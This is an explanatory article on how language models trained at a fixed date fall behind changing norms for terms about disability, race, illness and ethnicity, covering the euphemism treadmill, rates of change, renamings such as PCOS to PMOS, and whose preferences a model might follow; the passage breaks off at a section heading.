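# How language models handle terms whose acceptability changes after training

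## What changes when a term becomes unacceptable, and what in a language model stays fixed?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word in an enormous body of existing writing. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learns. Along with grammar and facts, the weights encode which words for a group of people, an illness or a disability are considered polite, dated or offensive. Communities keep revising these conventions after training ends, while the weights stay fixed for as long as the model is used. The words a model uses can therefore differ from those its readers now expect, and researchers have begun to measure this gap and try ways of closing it.

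"Mental retardation" is a well-documented case of such a revision. In 1974 the United States issued a ten-cent stamp captioned "Retarded Children Can Be Helped", which a stamp collector described in the American Dialect Society mailing-list thread *Non-negative 1974 connotation of the word retarded* (2012). The wording was official and well-meant. *Rosa's Law* (U.S. Congress, 2010), dated October 5, replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in a long list of federal education and health statutes. Congress deliberately changed only the name. The new term "shall have the same meaning" as the old one, nobody gains or loses eligibility for a program, and agencies that update their regulations must state the condition's former name.

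The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, in its report *Rosa's Law* (2010), explained that people had once considered the phrase "mental retardation" appropriate, but that within the previous 30 years it and its derivatives had also become insults aimed at people with and without disabilities. The phrase had itself replaced "imbecile", "moron", "idiot" and "feeble-minded" in federal statutes. Pacific Standard, in *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves*, follows the same history through the name of one professional body. Doctors founded it in 1876 as the Association of Medical Officers of American Institutions for Idiotic and Feebleminded Persons, which sounded compassionate at the time. By 1933 the group had dropped "idiotic and feebleminded", and two changes later, in 2007, it became the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities.

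Between the stamp and the statute, the *norm on a term* changed. This norm is a community's shared expectation that a word is acceptable, dated or offensive in a given use. The same word can have different norms in different uses. "Geriatric" is still neutral in medicine, as the linguist Kate Burridge notes in *Euphemism and Language Change*, though in everyday speech it had turned contemptuous by the 1960s. Norms can be measured even though people don't fully agree on them. Burridge doubts that even speakers of very similar backgrounds will ever agree completely on which words are polite, but when people in a British survey in 2000 rated 28 swearwords without any context, they had clear views on how severe each one was.

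Norms can also apply to word order. Rosa's Law replaced "a mentally retarded individual" with "an individual with an intellectual disability", which changes the term and also puts the person first. *Person-first language* names the person before the condition ("person with autism"), while *identity-first language* names the condition first ("autistic person").

### Four kinds of change

Linguists call it *pejoration* when a neutral or polite word takes on a negative sense. *Semantic Change Characterization with LLMs using Rhetorics* (2024) gives the example of Old English *stincan*, which covered sweet smells as well as bad ones before it became "stink". The use of "retarded" as a playground insult is an ordinary case of pejoration. Words can also improve, as "nice" did after once meaning "foolish", an example the usage blog Grammarphobia gives in *On the euphemism treadmill*.

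A word can also become less acceptable while its meaning stays the same. "Mental retardation" in the statutes is a clear case, because Congress wrote into the law that changing the term did not change the meaning. "Special needs" may also be losing acceptability. *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism* (Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 530 American adults read short scenarios and ranked four imaginary people, for instance as a roommate, a new pupil or a partner on a work project. Depending on the version, one of the four had "special needs", "a disability", a named condition such as blindness, or no label. Participants viewed the person with "special needs" less favorably than the same person with "a disability" or a named one. Even among people with a personal connection to disability, the euphemism did no better than the plain word, although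 many parents of disabled children prefer it. The experiment measured reactions at only one time, so it cannot show that the phrase has become less acceptable. The meaning was also not quite the same, because "special needs" made people think more of developmental disabilities. But the experiment does show that a phrase people choose out of kindness can leave a worse impression than the word it avoids.

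*Reclamation* happens when the group targeted by a slur adopts it as a neutral or positive name. "Queer" is a familiar English example. Burridge reports that many people now prefer it because it includes bisexual and trans people, whom "gay" and "lesbian" leave out. A reclaimed word does not become acceptable from every speaker at once, and the same sentence can be friendly from one person and hostile from another.

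Finally, an authority can rename something on a given day. The World Health Organization began using "mpox" for monkeypox on November 28, 2022, after reports of racist and stigmatizing language during that year's outbreak. WHO (2022) planned to use both names for a year, and kept "monkeypox" searchable in its classification of diseases so that older records would still match. A more recent case is polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal condition that affects more than 170 million women. On May 12, 2026, the Endocrine Society, in *Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome* (2026), announced that title as the condition's new name, PMOS for short, after a process involving more than 50 patient and professional organizations. According to HealthDay's *PCOS Renamed Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome*, the principles behind the choice included scientific accuracy as well as avoiding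 stigma, and the reference to cysts was dropped because it misdescribed the condition. Someone who writes "PCOS" today is using an outdated term, but it would be a stretch to call them offensive.

One word can go through several of these changes. "Retarded" became an insult, the insult made the clinical phrase offensive too, and a legislature then replaced the phrase on a fixed date. The four changes are still worth distinguishing because they probably leave different traces in the text from which a model learns. A new insulting sense shows up in the surrounding words, and *Semantic Change Characterization with LLMs using Rhetorics* proposes detecting it by comparing the sentiment around a word in two collections of texts. A word that has only fallen out of favor may appear in much the same sentences as before. The evidence of the change is that careful writers have stopped using the word,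 and an absence is harder to learn from. An official renaming comes with a dated announcement, but decades of older text use the old name, which was correct at the time.

### The euphemism treadmill

Polite replacements for unacceptable terms tend to become unacceptable themselves. In a 1974 article on terms for low intelligence, the linguist Sharon Henderson Taylor described this as a "euphemism cycle". In a passage that Wiktionary quotes under *euphemism treadmill*, she wrote that slang goes through a similar cycle, because slang words lose their force with use and speakers need new ones. She also connected the two cycles. An old euphemism often sounds more insulting than new slang, so words that polite speakers abandon can become insults.

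The psychologist Steven Pinker supplied the better-known name, the *euphemism treadmill*, in *The New York Times* on April 5, 1994. It refers to the repeated replacement of polite terms as each takes on the stigma of what it names. In Pinker's account, which Grammarphobia reproduces, people invent a polite word for something distasteful or emotionally loaded, the word becomes tainted by association, and people look for another, which then picks up negative connotations of its own. Pinker concluded that "concepts, not words, are in charge", meaning that a new name takes on the connotations of the concept without improving them. As a test of equality and mutual respect, Pinker proposed that names for minorities will stop changing once both have arrived.

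People noticed the pattern long before it had a name. "Names and Things", a 1916 article in the journal *The Hospital*, listed "madness", "lunacy", "insanity", "unsoundness of mind" and "nervous breakdown" as successive terms that each disguised the condition only for a while. Reformers wanted to rename lunatic asylums "mental hospitals". The article pointed out that "asylum" had been introduced as a gentler word for "madhouse", and predicted that the new name would lose its gentleness too. It proposed changing how people thought about the illness instead, arguing that people had stopped using polite names for the devil because hardly anyone still feared him.

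Burridge argues that a euphemism stops softening its subject when a new generation grows up hearing it as the plain word for the thing. Psychological research offers some support for this. In 1957, Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words and phrases on seven-point scales such as good to bad, and found that an unfavourable element tends to dominate how people interpret whatever surrounds it.

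Some euphemisms last, though. "Pass away" has been in use since the 14th century and "elderly" since the early 1600s, and both are still polite. McGlone, Beck and Pfiester argued in 2006 that familiarity protects a euphemism because listeners process a stock phrase without stopping to think about it, and people in their survey rated some very familiar phrases as more polite than unusual ones. Burridge replies that a phrase has to survive before it can become familiar, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, and admits that the long life of some euphemisms "remains a mystery". The treadmill is therefore a strong tendency with exceptions. A developer can use it to predict that a polite word for something stigmatized will probably become less acceptable, but not when that will happen or which word will replace it, and so could not use it to build next year's vocabulary into a model today.

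### Where a deployed system can hold a norm

A chatbot in public use usually consists of more than a single model. At least six of its parts can encode a norm about whether a term is acceptable, and some are much easier to change than others.

- The pretrained weights hold the usage that the model picked up from its training text, and changing them takes more training.
- Training-data filters remove documents before training starts, for instance pages that contain words on a blocklist. A developer can edit the list at any time, but the edit affects only models that train afterwards.
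- A *reward model* is a model trained on human comparisons to score answers, and developers use it to train another model, which drifts towards the wording that raters liked. To put new preferences into effect, the developer has to retrain the reward model and then train the main model against it.
- An *offensive-language classifier* is a separate model that labels or scores text as hateful, toxic or acceptable, and it can screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. A developer can replace it without touching the language model, though the replacement needs training of its own.
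- A written behaviour policy sets out how the model should act, which may include how it refers to people. Staff can rewrite the document in an afternoon, but the weights reflect the new version only after further training, unless the developer also places the text in the model's input.
- A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or a business customer puts ahead of every conversation, and changing it requires no training at all.

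These parts can conflict. A company might add the new name for a condition to its system prompt while the model's weights still make the old name more likely, or an outdated classifier might block a reclaimed word that the language model uses correctly.

Studies of classifiers often report a score called *macro F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class of text, precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

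F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If 50 of 1,000 posts are hateful, a classifier that labels every post acceptable is right 95% of the time. But its F1 is about 0.97 on acceptable posts and 0 on hateful ones, so its macro F1 is about 0.49.

### Lag at training and drift after training

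A model whose weights no longer change while people go on using it is a *frozen model*. Its *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff always comes before the release, sometimes long before. Pawel Jozefiak, in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, collected both dates for 20 models as of September 2026, and found that developers had published a cutoff for only half of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 13 months after its cutoff, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about two. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 falls in between, and the renaming of PCOS landed inside its window:

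| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 16 | Knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.6 |
| May 12 | PCOS becomes PMOS |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |

Eight weeks after the renaming, then, a brand-new model reached the public with little or nothing about it in its training data.

*Lag at training* is the gap, on the day training ends, between current usage and the usage a model has learned. It exists partly because much of the training text is older than the model. *Drift after training* is the further gap that opens as norms change while the model stays fixed. PMOS counts towards GPT-5.6's lag if training ended after May 12, and towards its drift if training ended before then.

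Suppose that when training ends, 80% of a community rejects a certain word, but the model uses it about as freely as people did when only 50% rejected it. The lag is 30 points. Two years later, 95% reject the word and the model has not changed, so the total gap is 45 points, of which 30 are lag and 15 are drift. If rejection had instead fallen to 70%, drift would be minus 10 points, and the unchanged model would seem more current than it did when training ended.

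A developer can reduce lag before release by using more recent text or ratings. Drift starts after training ends, so addressing it requires either a method that works on a finished model or a new model. *Retrieval* means fetching documents, such as a current style guide, when a question is asked and adding them to the model's input. *Dated conditioning* means training or prompting a model with a date so that it answers as of that time. Retraining changes the model's weights, but drift starts again once the retraining ends.

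## How fast do norms on terms change, and do they ever turn back?

How far a frozen model falls behind current norms depends on how fast those norms change. Researchers have measured that speed for some terms, and it varies widely. American pollsters replaced one word with another in about five years around 1970. Over two centuries, Spanish speakers have mostly, but not entirely, given up one of their two past subjunctives. A few words that careful writers had learned to avoid have also come back into use.

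### A switch in five years

Tom W. Smith's *Changing Racial Labels* (1992) traces four successive names for Black Americans. "Colored" was the standard term in the mid- to late 19th century. "Negro" had overtaken it by the 1930s, "Black" took over around 1970, and "African American" began to rival it at the end of 1988. Each shift was a change in whether people accepted an existing word. "Colored", "Negro", "black" and "African" were all established English terms in early colonial times, and "African American" goes back at least to the late 1700s.

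The switch from "colored" to "Negro" was slow. Black leaders such as Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois backed "Negro" in the late 19th century, yet "colored" was still in general use in the middle of the 20th. The switch from "Negro" to "Black" was very fast. From the late 1950s, critics attacked "Negro" as a name that white people had imposed. "Black" was at first the word of radicals, and in the 1967 book *Black Power*, the activist Stokely Carmichael urged people to abandon "Negro".

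Gallup caught the change halfway. In a May 1969 poll for *Newsweek*, its interviewers asked a national sample of Black Americans which of four names they liked most and which least:

| Name | Chose it as least liked | Chose it as most liked |
|---|---|---|
| Negroes | 11% | 38% |
| Afro-Americans | 11% | 10% |
| Blacks | 26% | 19% |
| Colored people | 32% | 20% |

In one poll, twice as many people picked "Negroes" as "Blacks", and more people disliked "Blacks" than liked it. Smith reports that by 1974 a clear majority favored "Black". The two polls aren't strictly comparable, because the 1974 one, by the polling firm Roper, asked respondents what the people they met from day to day preferred to be called.

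But Smith also found the same jump in the wording of survey questions. Pollsters depend on people's willingness to answer, so they try neither to lead popular usage nor to fall behind it. Smith searched a large archive of questions from national surveys. Among questions that named the group, the share using "Black" rose from 2.6% in 1965–69 to 84.1% in 1970–74. (The first figure leaves out questions about "black power", and the second counts some questions that used two terms at once, so the real jump was probably a bit less steep.) A language model trained on the questions of the late 1960s would have been out of date on most new questionnaires within five years.

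Ordinary people moved more slowly than pollsters. In a 1982 national survey, 61% of Black respondents born after 1942 favored "Black", but only 40% of those born before 1933 did. Official forms changed last. The U.S. Census Bureau still printed "Negro" beside "Black" and "African Am." on its 2010 census form, and announced only in 2013 that it would drop the word from its surveys. The date when "Negro" became unacceptable can therefore differ by about four decades, depending on whose usage one looks at.

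### The half-life of a stigmatizing word

Most norms change gradually, and the old word usually declines over years. We can describe the pace with a half-life, the time it takes for the word's share of usage to fall by half.

Addiction research shows how much usage can change in a decade. For *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance*, Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues (2025) searched the abstracts of all 6,065 grants that the U.S. National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) began funding between fiscal years 2013 and 2023. They looked for nine terms that the institute asks writers to avoid. Two of them, "abuse" and "habit", describe behavior, and the other seven, including "addict", "abuser" and "user", describe people. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the nine fell from 53.8% in 2013 to 25.5% in 2023.

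On average the share fell by 8% a year, so each year's figure was about 0.92 times the one before. If r is that yearly ratio, then

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln r

and ln 0.5 / ln 0.92 comes to about 8.3 years. The steady rate is a simplification, but not a bad one: ten years at 0.92 would take 53.8% down to 23.4%, which is close to the real figure.

The pace wasn't constant, and the changes in it are interesting. Up to 2017 the share fell by about 5% a year. In January 2017 the White House drug policy office issued guidance on non-stigmatizing language, and over the next four years the share fell by 11% a year, which is a half-life of about 6 years. In 2021 NIDA published guidance of its own. One might expect a further drop, since these were researchers asking NIDA for money. But the estimated decline after 2021 was only 4% a year, and the data are also compatible with no decline at all. The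 study has no comparison group, so it can't show that the 2017 guidance caused the faster fall. It does suggest that another official document doesn't automatically speed things up. "Abuse" was the most common of the nine terms in every year, and it's hard not to notice that the word is in the institute's own name. (The researchers excluded those mentions.)

For a model that stays in use for two years, a half-life of eight years means a modest change. A word in 30% of new texts when training ends would be in about 25% two years later. Anyone comparing thousands of documents would see the difference, but someone chatting with the model probably wouldn't.

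Books change more slowly still. In *Who you are or what you have*, Kang, Baes and colleagues (2026) tracked the spread of person-first language for 15 conditions, most related to mental health. For each condition, they counted identity-first phrases like "autistic person" and person-first phrases like "person with autism", then calculated the identity-first share. They used books published from 1980 to 2019 in Google's digitized collection, and news articles published from 2010 to 2025 in a collection covering 20 countries.

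Disability activists began promoting person-first language in the 1980s. In the books, the average share of plural phrases that were identity-first ("autistic people") fell from about 0.62 in 1980 to 0.32 in 2019, while the share for singular phrases fell from 0.81 to 0.51. The plural figures imply a half-life of about 41 years, though the share fell faster early on than later. The reason for the large gap between singular and plural is unclear. Kang and colleagues had predicted it because they expected people to see individuals as more solid and stable than groups, and so as a better fit for a claim about identity.

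Specialists can change their usage much faster. Kang and colleagues cite two older studies of article titles in rehabilitation journals, where the person-first share rose from 27% in 1984–85 to 71% in 1988. The same norm took decades to spread through published books.

### Decrees and imitation

Some changes take three years and others take a century. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018) examines 2,541 pairs of competing forms in English and Spanish books from 1800 to 2008. The pairs are spellings, verb endings and everyday synonyms such as "garbage" and "rubbish". Because they have nothing to do with offense, they are a limited guide to slurs and polite terms, but a clean test of how authority affects the speed of change.

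The Royal Spanish Academy decreed 23 of the changes, such as the replacement of "quando" ("when") with "cuando" in 1815. Another 900 were American spellings such as "center", which dictionaries recommended but could not enforce. The remaining 1,618 happened without significant pressure from any authority. Most of these were Spanish verbs, whose past subjunctive can end in either *-ra* or *-se*.

Amato and colleagues fitted all three groups with one small model of how writers choose. When an authority backs the new form and some stubborn writers hold on to the old one, the equation is

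n(t+1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ) n(t) + (1 − c) γ

Here n(t) is the new form's share of usage in year t. A fraction c of writers always keep the old form. Among everyone else, a fraction γ (gamma) follow the authority's recommendation, and the rest use each form about as often as they currently see it in print. Each year the gap between n and its final level is multiplied by (1 − c)(1 − γ), so the half-life formula works here too.

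For the Academy's decrees, the best fit was γ = 0.2 and c = 0.006, which gives a yearly factor of 0.795 and a half-life of about 3 years. With these values, the new spelling rises from 42% of uses in the year of the reform to about 69% three years later. For the American spellings, γ was only 0.02 and the half-life was about 30 years. Where nobody in authority took sides, γ was practically zero, and the change depended entirely on a small minority committed to the new form. The *-se* subjunctive fell from roughly 80% of uses to 20% in two centuries, halving about once every hundred years.

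With the same conversion, the other records can go on the same scale:

| Old form | Who pushed for change | Approximate half-life |
|---|---|---|
| "Negro" and "colored" in U.S. survey questions | Activists | 2 years |
| Old Spanish spellings | A national academy | 3 years |
| Stigmatizing addiction terms in grant abstracts | Government offices | 8 years (6 at the fastest) |
| British spellings in U.S. books | Dictionary makers | 30 years |
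| "Autistic people" and similar plurals in books | Activists, then style guides | 40 years |
| Spanish *-se* subjunctive | Nobody in particular | 100 years |

These figures are rough, and the first and last rest on only two points in time. Even so, the top row suggests that norms can change faster without a decree than with one. No academy told American pollsters to write "Black". They were a small group of professionals who watched each other and risked losing respondents if they used the wrong word, and apparently that was enough to make them switch.

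Amato and colleagues also found that a decree never quite eliminates the old spelling. After the sudden drop, its use stayed at a low level. "Quando" still appeared in Spanish books as late as 1977, mainly because historians quote old documents and publishers reprint old books. The same must be true of outdated names for people, and language models are trained on the reprints and quotations along with everything else.

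A decree also changes only the text that its author controls. Rosa's Law, which replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability", became law less than eleven months after its introduction in November 2009, but it covered only a list of federal statutes and left the states free to keep the old wording. Some states, including Maryland, Wyoming and Tennessee, had already dropped it, and the Senate committee credited their efforts with prompting the federal law. Others had settled on different replacements, such as "cognitive disability".

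In a more recent official change, three international liver associations in 2023 renamed nonalcoholic fatty liver disease, which affects about a quarter of the world's population. The new name is "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease", or MASLD ("steatotic" just means fatty). *From Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease to Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* (Alabdul Razzak, Noureddin and Trivedi, 2024) describes how a panel of 236 people answered four rounds of surveys between April 2022 and January 2023. Of the panel, 74% agreed that the disease needed a new name, 66% found "fatty" stigmatizing, and 61% found "nonalcoholic" stigmatizing. The change also had scientific reasons, since the old name defined the disease by what didn't cause it.

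How quickly the new name for nonalcoholic fatty liver disease was adopted depended on who had to make the change and what they had to do. *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* describes a laboratory service that switched in 2024 by relabeling the results it sends to doctors and mailing them a newsletter. Alabdul Razzak and colleagues noted in early 2024 that the wider community was slow to adopt the new name, and *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease*, a 2025 review, found the two names still used as synonyms. None of the three papers gives a usage rate, so we can't calculate a half-life for the old name from them. But a model that writes "nonalcoholic fatty liver disease" in 2026 is using a name that many doctors still recognize and some still write.

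### Words that came back

So far, the old form has lost ground in every change. Kang and colleagues had also expected to find a reversal, because in the 2010s some disability scholars and psychologists turned against person-first language. These critics argued that "person with autism" treats autism as something unwanted and separable from the person, and they recommended "autistic person" instead.

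On average across the 15 conditions, the decline in the identity-first share in books slowed but did not reverse. In the news articles, the share was flat from 2010 to 2025. It showed no clear upswing around 2020, when the American Psychological Association accepted identity-first language after decades of recommending person-first language in its publication manual.

The average includes terms that moved in opposite directions, though. "Autistic" did turn back: its share in books fell and then rose, and its share in the news rose at a rate equivalent to roughly 18 percentage points between 2010 and 2025. "Alcoholic" and "dyslexic" also rose. Over the same years, "obese" and "depressed" lost ground to "person with obesity" and "person with depression". A model that had learned the general rule "put the person first" would have matched current usage increasingly well for obesity and increasingly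 badly for autism.

The news figures are uncertain because some of the phrases were rare in some years and the count covers only two patterns. "Alcoholic person" might have gained on "person with alcoholism" because writers moved to an uncounted third phrase, "person with alcohol use disorder". This would explain how "alcoholic" could rise in the news while it was on NIDA's list of words for researchers to avoid. The return to "autistic" is easier to explain, since it fits a campaign that had asked for that word.

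A much uglier return has happened on X, formerly Twitter, where posts containing "retard" surged after its owner, Elon Musk, used the word in January 2025. Benton and Peterka-Benton (2025), in *Use of Slur Triples on X*, measured a rise of 207.5% and counted 312,642 posts. On November 27, 2025, President Donald Trump used a form of the word about the governor of Minnesota. In *"R-Word" Slurs Triple on X* (2025), Benton and Peterka-Benton found a rise of 225.7% by the next day and 1,129,438 posts in a week. They also report that use never fell back to its old level after the January spike. According to Disability Scoop's *'R-Word' Use Surges Following Trump Post* (2025), a researcher on the project said the word had been "inching up for quite some time" before Trump's post.

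This is limited evidence that the norm has turned back. The count of posts includes people condemning the word, and Benton and Peterka-Benton checked the tone of only the most popular ones, which were enthusiastic. The posts also come from a single platform, X, where enforcement of rules against slurs had weakened. Most importantly, nobody in these posts was bringing back the word's old clinical sense. The most-viewed accounts used it as an insult, which works only if people still hear it as one. The penalty for saying the word in public seems to have weakened, but the norm against describing a person as "mentally retarded" may not have changed at all.

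A change like this is awkward for anyone who wants a model to keep up with usage. If a developer trained a new model on posts from late 2025, the newer text would contain the slur more often, much of the time in approving contexts, so the older model would probably be more polite.

By most accounts, such returns are rare. *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words* quotes Kate Burridge's view that very few euphemisms "come back from the abyss" once they have become taboo words. "Autistic" doesn't contradict this, since it had only gone out of fashion among people who followed style guides. "Black" comes closer to being an exception, since in 1963 both Black and white college students rated "black person" much less favorably than "Negro", and some people considered "black" derogatory. Smith notes that "Negro" had earlier lost its use as a slur and become the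 respectful term, before falling out of favor again.

### Could anyone have seen the next change coming?

Some of these records fit the euphemism treadmill well, with terms moving in one direction, from acceptable to offensive. "Mental retardation" became a slur within about 30 years, and Gernsbacher and colleagues argue that "special needs" is now worse than the words it was supposed to soften. The pattern also appears in German. *Wir Körperbehinderten wollen aber ebenfalls keine Krüppel mehr sein*, a 2025 study whose title means roughly "But we physically disabled people don't want to be cripples anymore either", traces the rise and disappearance of a series of German terms for disability since the start of the 20th century.

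Word order may pick up stigma over time, just as individual words do. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work by Morton Ann Gernsbacher, which found that writers use person-first language most for the most stigmatized disabilities, and more for children with disabilities than for children without. If readers mostly see "person with" before conditions that people look down on, the phrasing may itself become a sign of stigma. That was one of the complaints that brought back "autistic person".

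The racial labels fit less well, though they were among the original examples. In *The Euphemism Treadmill* (2024), a repost of the 1994 article, Pinker points out that rejected and accepted names can be near-synonyms, as with "colored people" and "people of color", or "Negro" (Spanish for "black") and "black". The meaning of the words therefore can't explain why one is offensive, and Pinker concludes that attitudes towards the group must be driving the turnover. Smith quotes a similar claim from the disability advocate Evan Kemp, that names for a group that society shuns will change "every generation or so" until society accepts the group.

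In December 1988, terms still seemed to be changing on the same timetable. About twenty years after "Black" replaced "Negro", Black leaders meeting in Chicago proposed replacing "Black" with "African American", and Jesse Jackson announced the campaign. Within months, the *Washington Post* and the *Los Angeles Times* were using the new term four or five times as often. Smith wrote in 1992 that it remained to be seen whether "Black" would fall out of use as "Negro" had.

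"African American" did not replace "Black". In Gallup's polls from 1991 to 2019, large majorities of Black Americans said that either name was fine with them. In 2019, 64% had no preference and the rest were split almost evenly. When an NBC News and *Wall Street Journal* poll in 2011 left out the "doesn't matter" option, 42% chose "Black" and 35% "African American". "Black" has now been acceptable for more than half a century, and "African American" has been accepted alongside it for over thirty years. Pinker takes stable names as a sign that equality and mutual respect have been achieved. Unless one believes that this happened around 1990, names must be able to stabilize for some other reason.

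Smith offers a plausible explanation for why "African American" caught on without making "Black" shameful. The campaigners of the 1960s had attacked "Negro" as a word of subservience, while those of 1988 mostly praised "African American" for its link to a culture and a homeland, and had less to say against "Black". If this is right, the best warning sign that a current word will become unacceptable is campaigners telling people that it is insulting. If they only offer a nicer alternative, both words may remain polite.

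Other warning signs, such as a term's popularity among young people, have a mixed record. Age differences would have correctly predicted the shift to "Black". After a riot in Newark in 1967, half of the young Black men who had taken part described themselves as "Black", compared with a third of those who hadn't, and younger people went on favoring the word for years. A similar age gap appeared in 1989, when 30% of Black adults under 30 preferred "African American", compared with 12% of those aged 50 and over, but that term never replaced "Black".

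Experts have also misjudged how terms would be received. In 1966 the psychologist John E. Williams predicted that efforts to give "black" positive associations would fail, because the link between white and good was too deeply rooted in literature, religion and the mass media. But by 1969 Black students rated the word significantly more positively than in 1963. In 2020 a group of liver experts proposed "metabolic dysfunction-associated fatty liver disease" as an improvement on the old name. The new name kept the word "fatty", and a larger panel replaced it three years later.

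The euphemism treadmill doesn't predict when a word will become unacceptable or what will replace it, and neither age nor expertise fills those gaps. It can also be wrong about which words are at risk, because it doesn't account for "autistic" becoming more popular. "Intellectual disability" will be a test of the theory. The term has been in federal law for 16 years, and if it follows its predecessor, it should face serious objections by about 2040.

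### The case for changing words anyway

The best-known case for replacing terms, even though the replacements will go bad too, comes from the linguist John McWhorter, in an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that Language Hat's *McWhorter on The Euphemism Treadmill* quotes at length. McWhorter accepts that this cycle, the "treadmill" of the title, will continue. "Crippled" began as a sympathetic word, picked up people's contempt for the disabled, and gave way to "handicapped", which picked up the same contempt and gave way to "disabled". People can change a word much faster than they can change what they think, so the new word always takes on the old attitude. McWhorter calls constant renewal a "healthy process" and compares it to putting on clean underwear, which is worth doing even though it will need washing again.

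The opposite view is much older than Pinker's phrase. In 1928 a reader named Roland Barton urged W. E. B. Du Bois to stop using "Negro", and Du Bois replied in a letter that Smith reprints, "It's not the name—it's the Thing that counts." Some readers of Language Hat similarly argued that the stigma belongs to the condition, so new words can't remove it. They added that everyone has to keep learning new vocabulary, and that people with the right education and friends can look down on those who haven't heard the latest term.

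Another reader replied that walking into an air-conditioned room does nothing about global warming either, but people still feel better inside. If a woman finds "crippled" hurtful today, her life is a little better when people stop saying it, even if her grandchildren come to hate the word that replaced it. This seems right as far as it goes, and it means a new word can be worth adopting even if it helps only for a while.

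A new term has to help for a while before it goes stale, and not every one will. McWhorter sees this too. When an advocacy group suggested replacing "mentally ill" with "person living with a mental health condition", he called the idea "not only clumsy but futile", in a passage that Language Log's *Curated language* quotes. That is a little hard to reconcile with his comparison of euphemisms to underwear, which needs regular changing. If every replacement eventually goes stale, futility can't be what is wrong with this one, so the objection has to rest on its clumsiness.

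The experimental evidence is thin. *What should we call mental ill health* reviews a study in which undergraduates had the same attitudes towards a person whether the label was "mental disease", "mental disorder", "mental health problem" or "mental illness". Another study, with people who had had a mental illness, found that the wording had no effect on several measures of stigma, while a third found that "mental disorder" made people want to keep more distance. All of these labels were fairly respectable when the researchers tested them, so although the results look bad for renewal, they don't test McWhorter's argument, which is about getting rid of a word that has already gone bad.

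## Whose norm should a model follow when people disagree?

Whether a model's language is out of date depends on the standard used, and people disagree about which standard that should be. A developer could have the model follow the people a word refers to, most speakers of the language, a style guide, a government, or the user's own wording. These standards often lead to the same choice. Hardly anyone now defends "feeble-minded", for example. When the standards differ, the same model can be current by one and decades out of date by another.

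### The people named

We already accept that people can decide what name they go by, and the same argument supports following the norm of the people a term describes. If a colleague introduces herself as Elizabeth, you don't call her Liz, however many other people would. The people a term describes are also harmed most when it carries contempt.

But the preferred term depends a lot on who is asked. Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman, in *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language*, surveyed Americans with different connections to autism. The 728 respondents included 299 autistic adults, 87% of whom preferred identity-first language ("autistic person"), according to DO-IT's *What are language preferences regarding autism?* (2025). Disability Scoop's *'Autistic' Or 'Person With Autism'?* (2022) reports that autism professionals, relatives and friends leaned towards "person with autism",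 while people with no connection to autism were split fairly evenly.

Asking only autistic people doesn't settle the matter either. In *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?*, Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren (2022) asked 1,026 autistic adults in the Netherlands which term they preferred, and 68.3% chose a person-first term. *Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language*, a 2025 review by Schuck, Chetcuti and colleagues, covered 19 studies with 6,350 participants and found no consensus. Of the 14 studies that asked which term people preferred, 10 found more support for identity-first language, but even in those 10, between 4% and 39% of participants preferred person-first. All 19 studies took place online, and probably few participants had an intellectual disability, so researchers have heard little from autistic people who do.

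Knowing which words people accept may be more useful to a model than knowing which they like best. Schuck and colleagues found seven studies that measured acceptance. Depending on the study, about 40% to 97% of participants accepted identity-first terms, and 5% to 53% accepted person-first ones. Only 8% to 45% accepted the seemingly diplomatic "on the spectrum". Choosing between "Black" and "African American" is much easier, because "it does not matter" was the most common answer in every subgroup of Black Americans that Gallup polled in 2019.

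"Latinx", a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina", is the hardest case for this standard. Critics say that English speakers are imposing it on Hispanic culture, that it breaks the rules of Spanish, and that it is hard to pronounce. Supporters value it because it includes people whom the masculine and feminine forms leave out. Some of its earliest uses come from Latin America. Pew Research Center's *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (2024) reports that 47% of Hispanic adults had heard of the word by late 2023, but only 4% had ever used it for themselves. Of those who had heard of it, 75% said people should not use it for the Hispanic population, up from 65% in 2019.

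The newest figures are no kinder to it. In October 2025, Pew asked 4,923 Hispanic adults which term they preferred for the whole group, with these results in Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them*:

| Preferred term | Share of Hispanic adults |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 54% |
| Latino | 30% |
| Latinx | 1% |
| Latine | 1% |
| No preference | 14% |

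In 2023, about half of Latinos had never heard of the word "Latinx", and most of those who had heard of it rejected it. But 4% (about 1.9 million people) had used it for themselves, and the share was 13% among lesbian, gay and bisexual Latinos. Some use it because the usual words leave them out. A rule that models should follow the preference of the people named must also specify whose preference counts when those people disagree.

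Even among people in the 2023 survey who had called themselves Latinx, only 24% preferred "Latinx" or "Latine" as the name for the whole Hispanic population. A model could therefore write "Hispanic" or "Latino" for the population and "Latinx" for a person who uses it, and offend few people on either side. When a model knows where someone's family comes from, it may not need an umbrella term, since 53% of Hispanic adults most often describe themselves with a label that includes their country or place of origin, such as "Mexican" or "Cuban American".

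### What most people say

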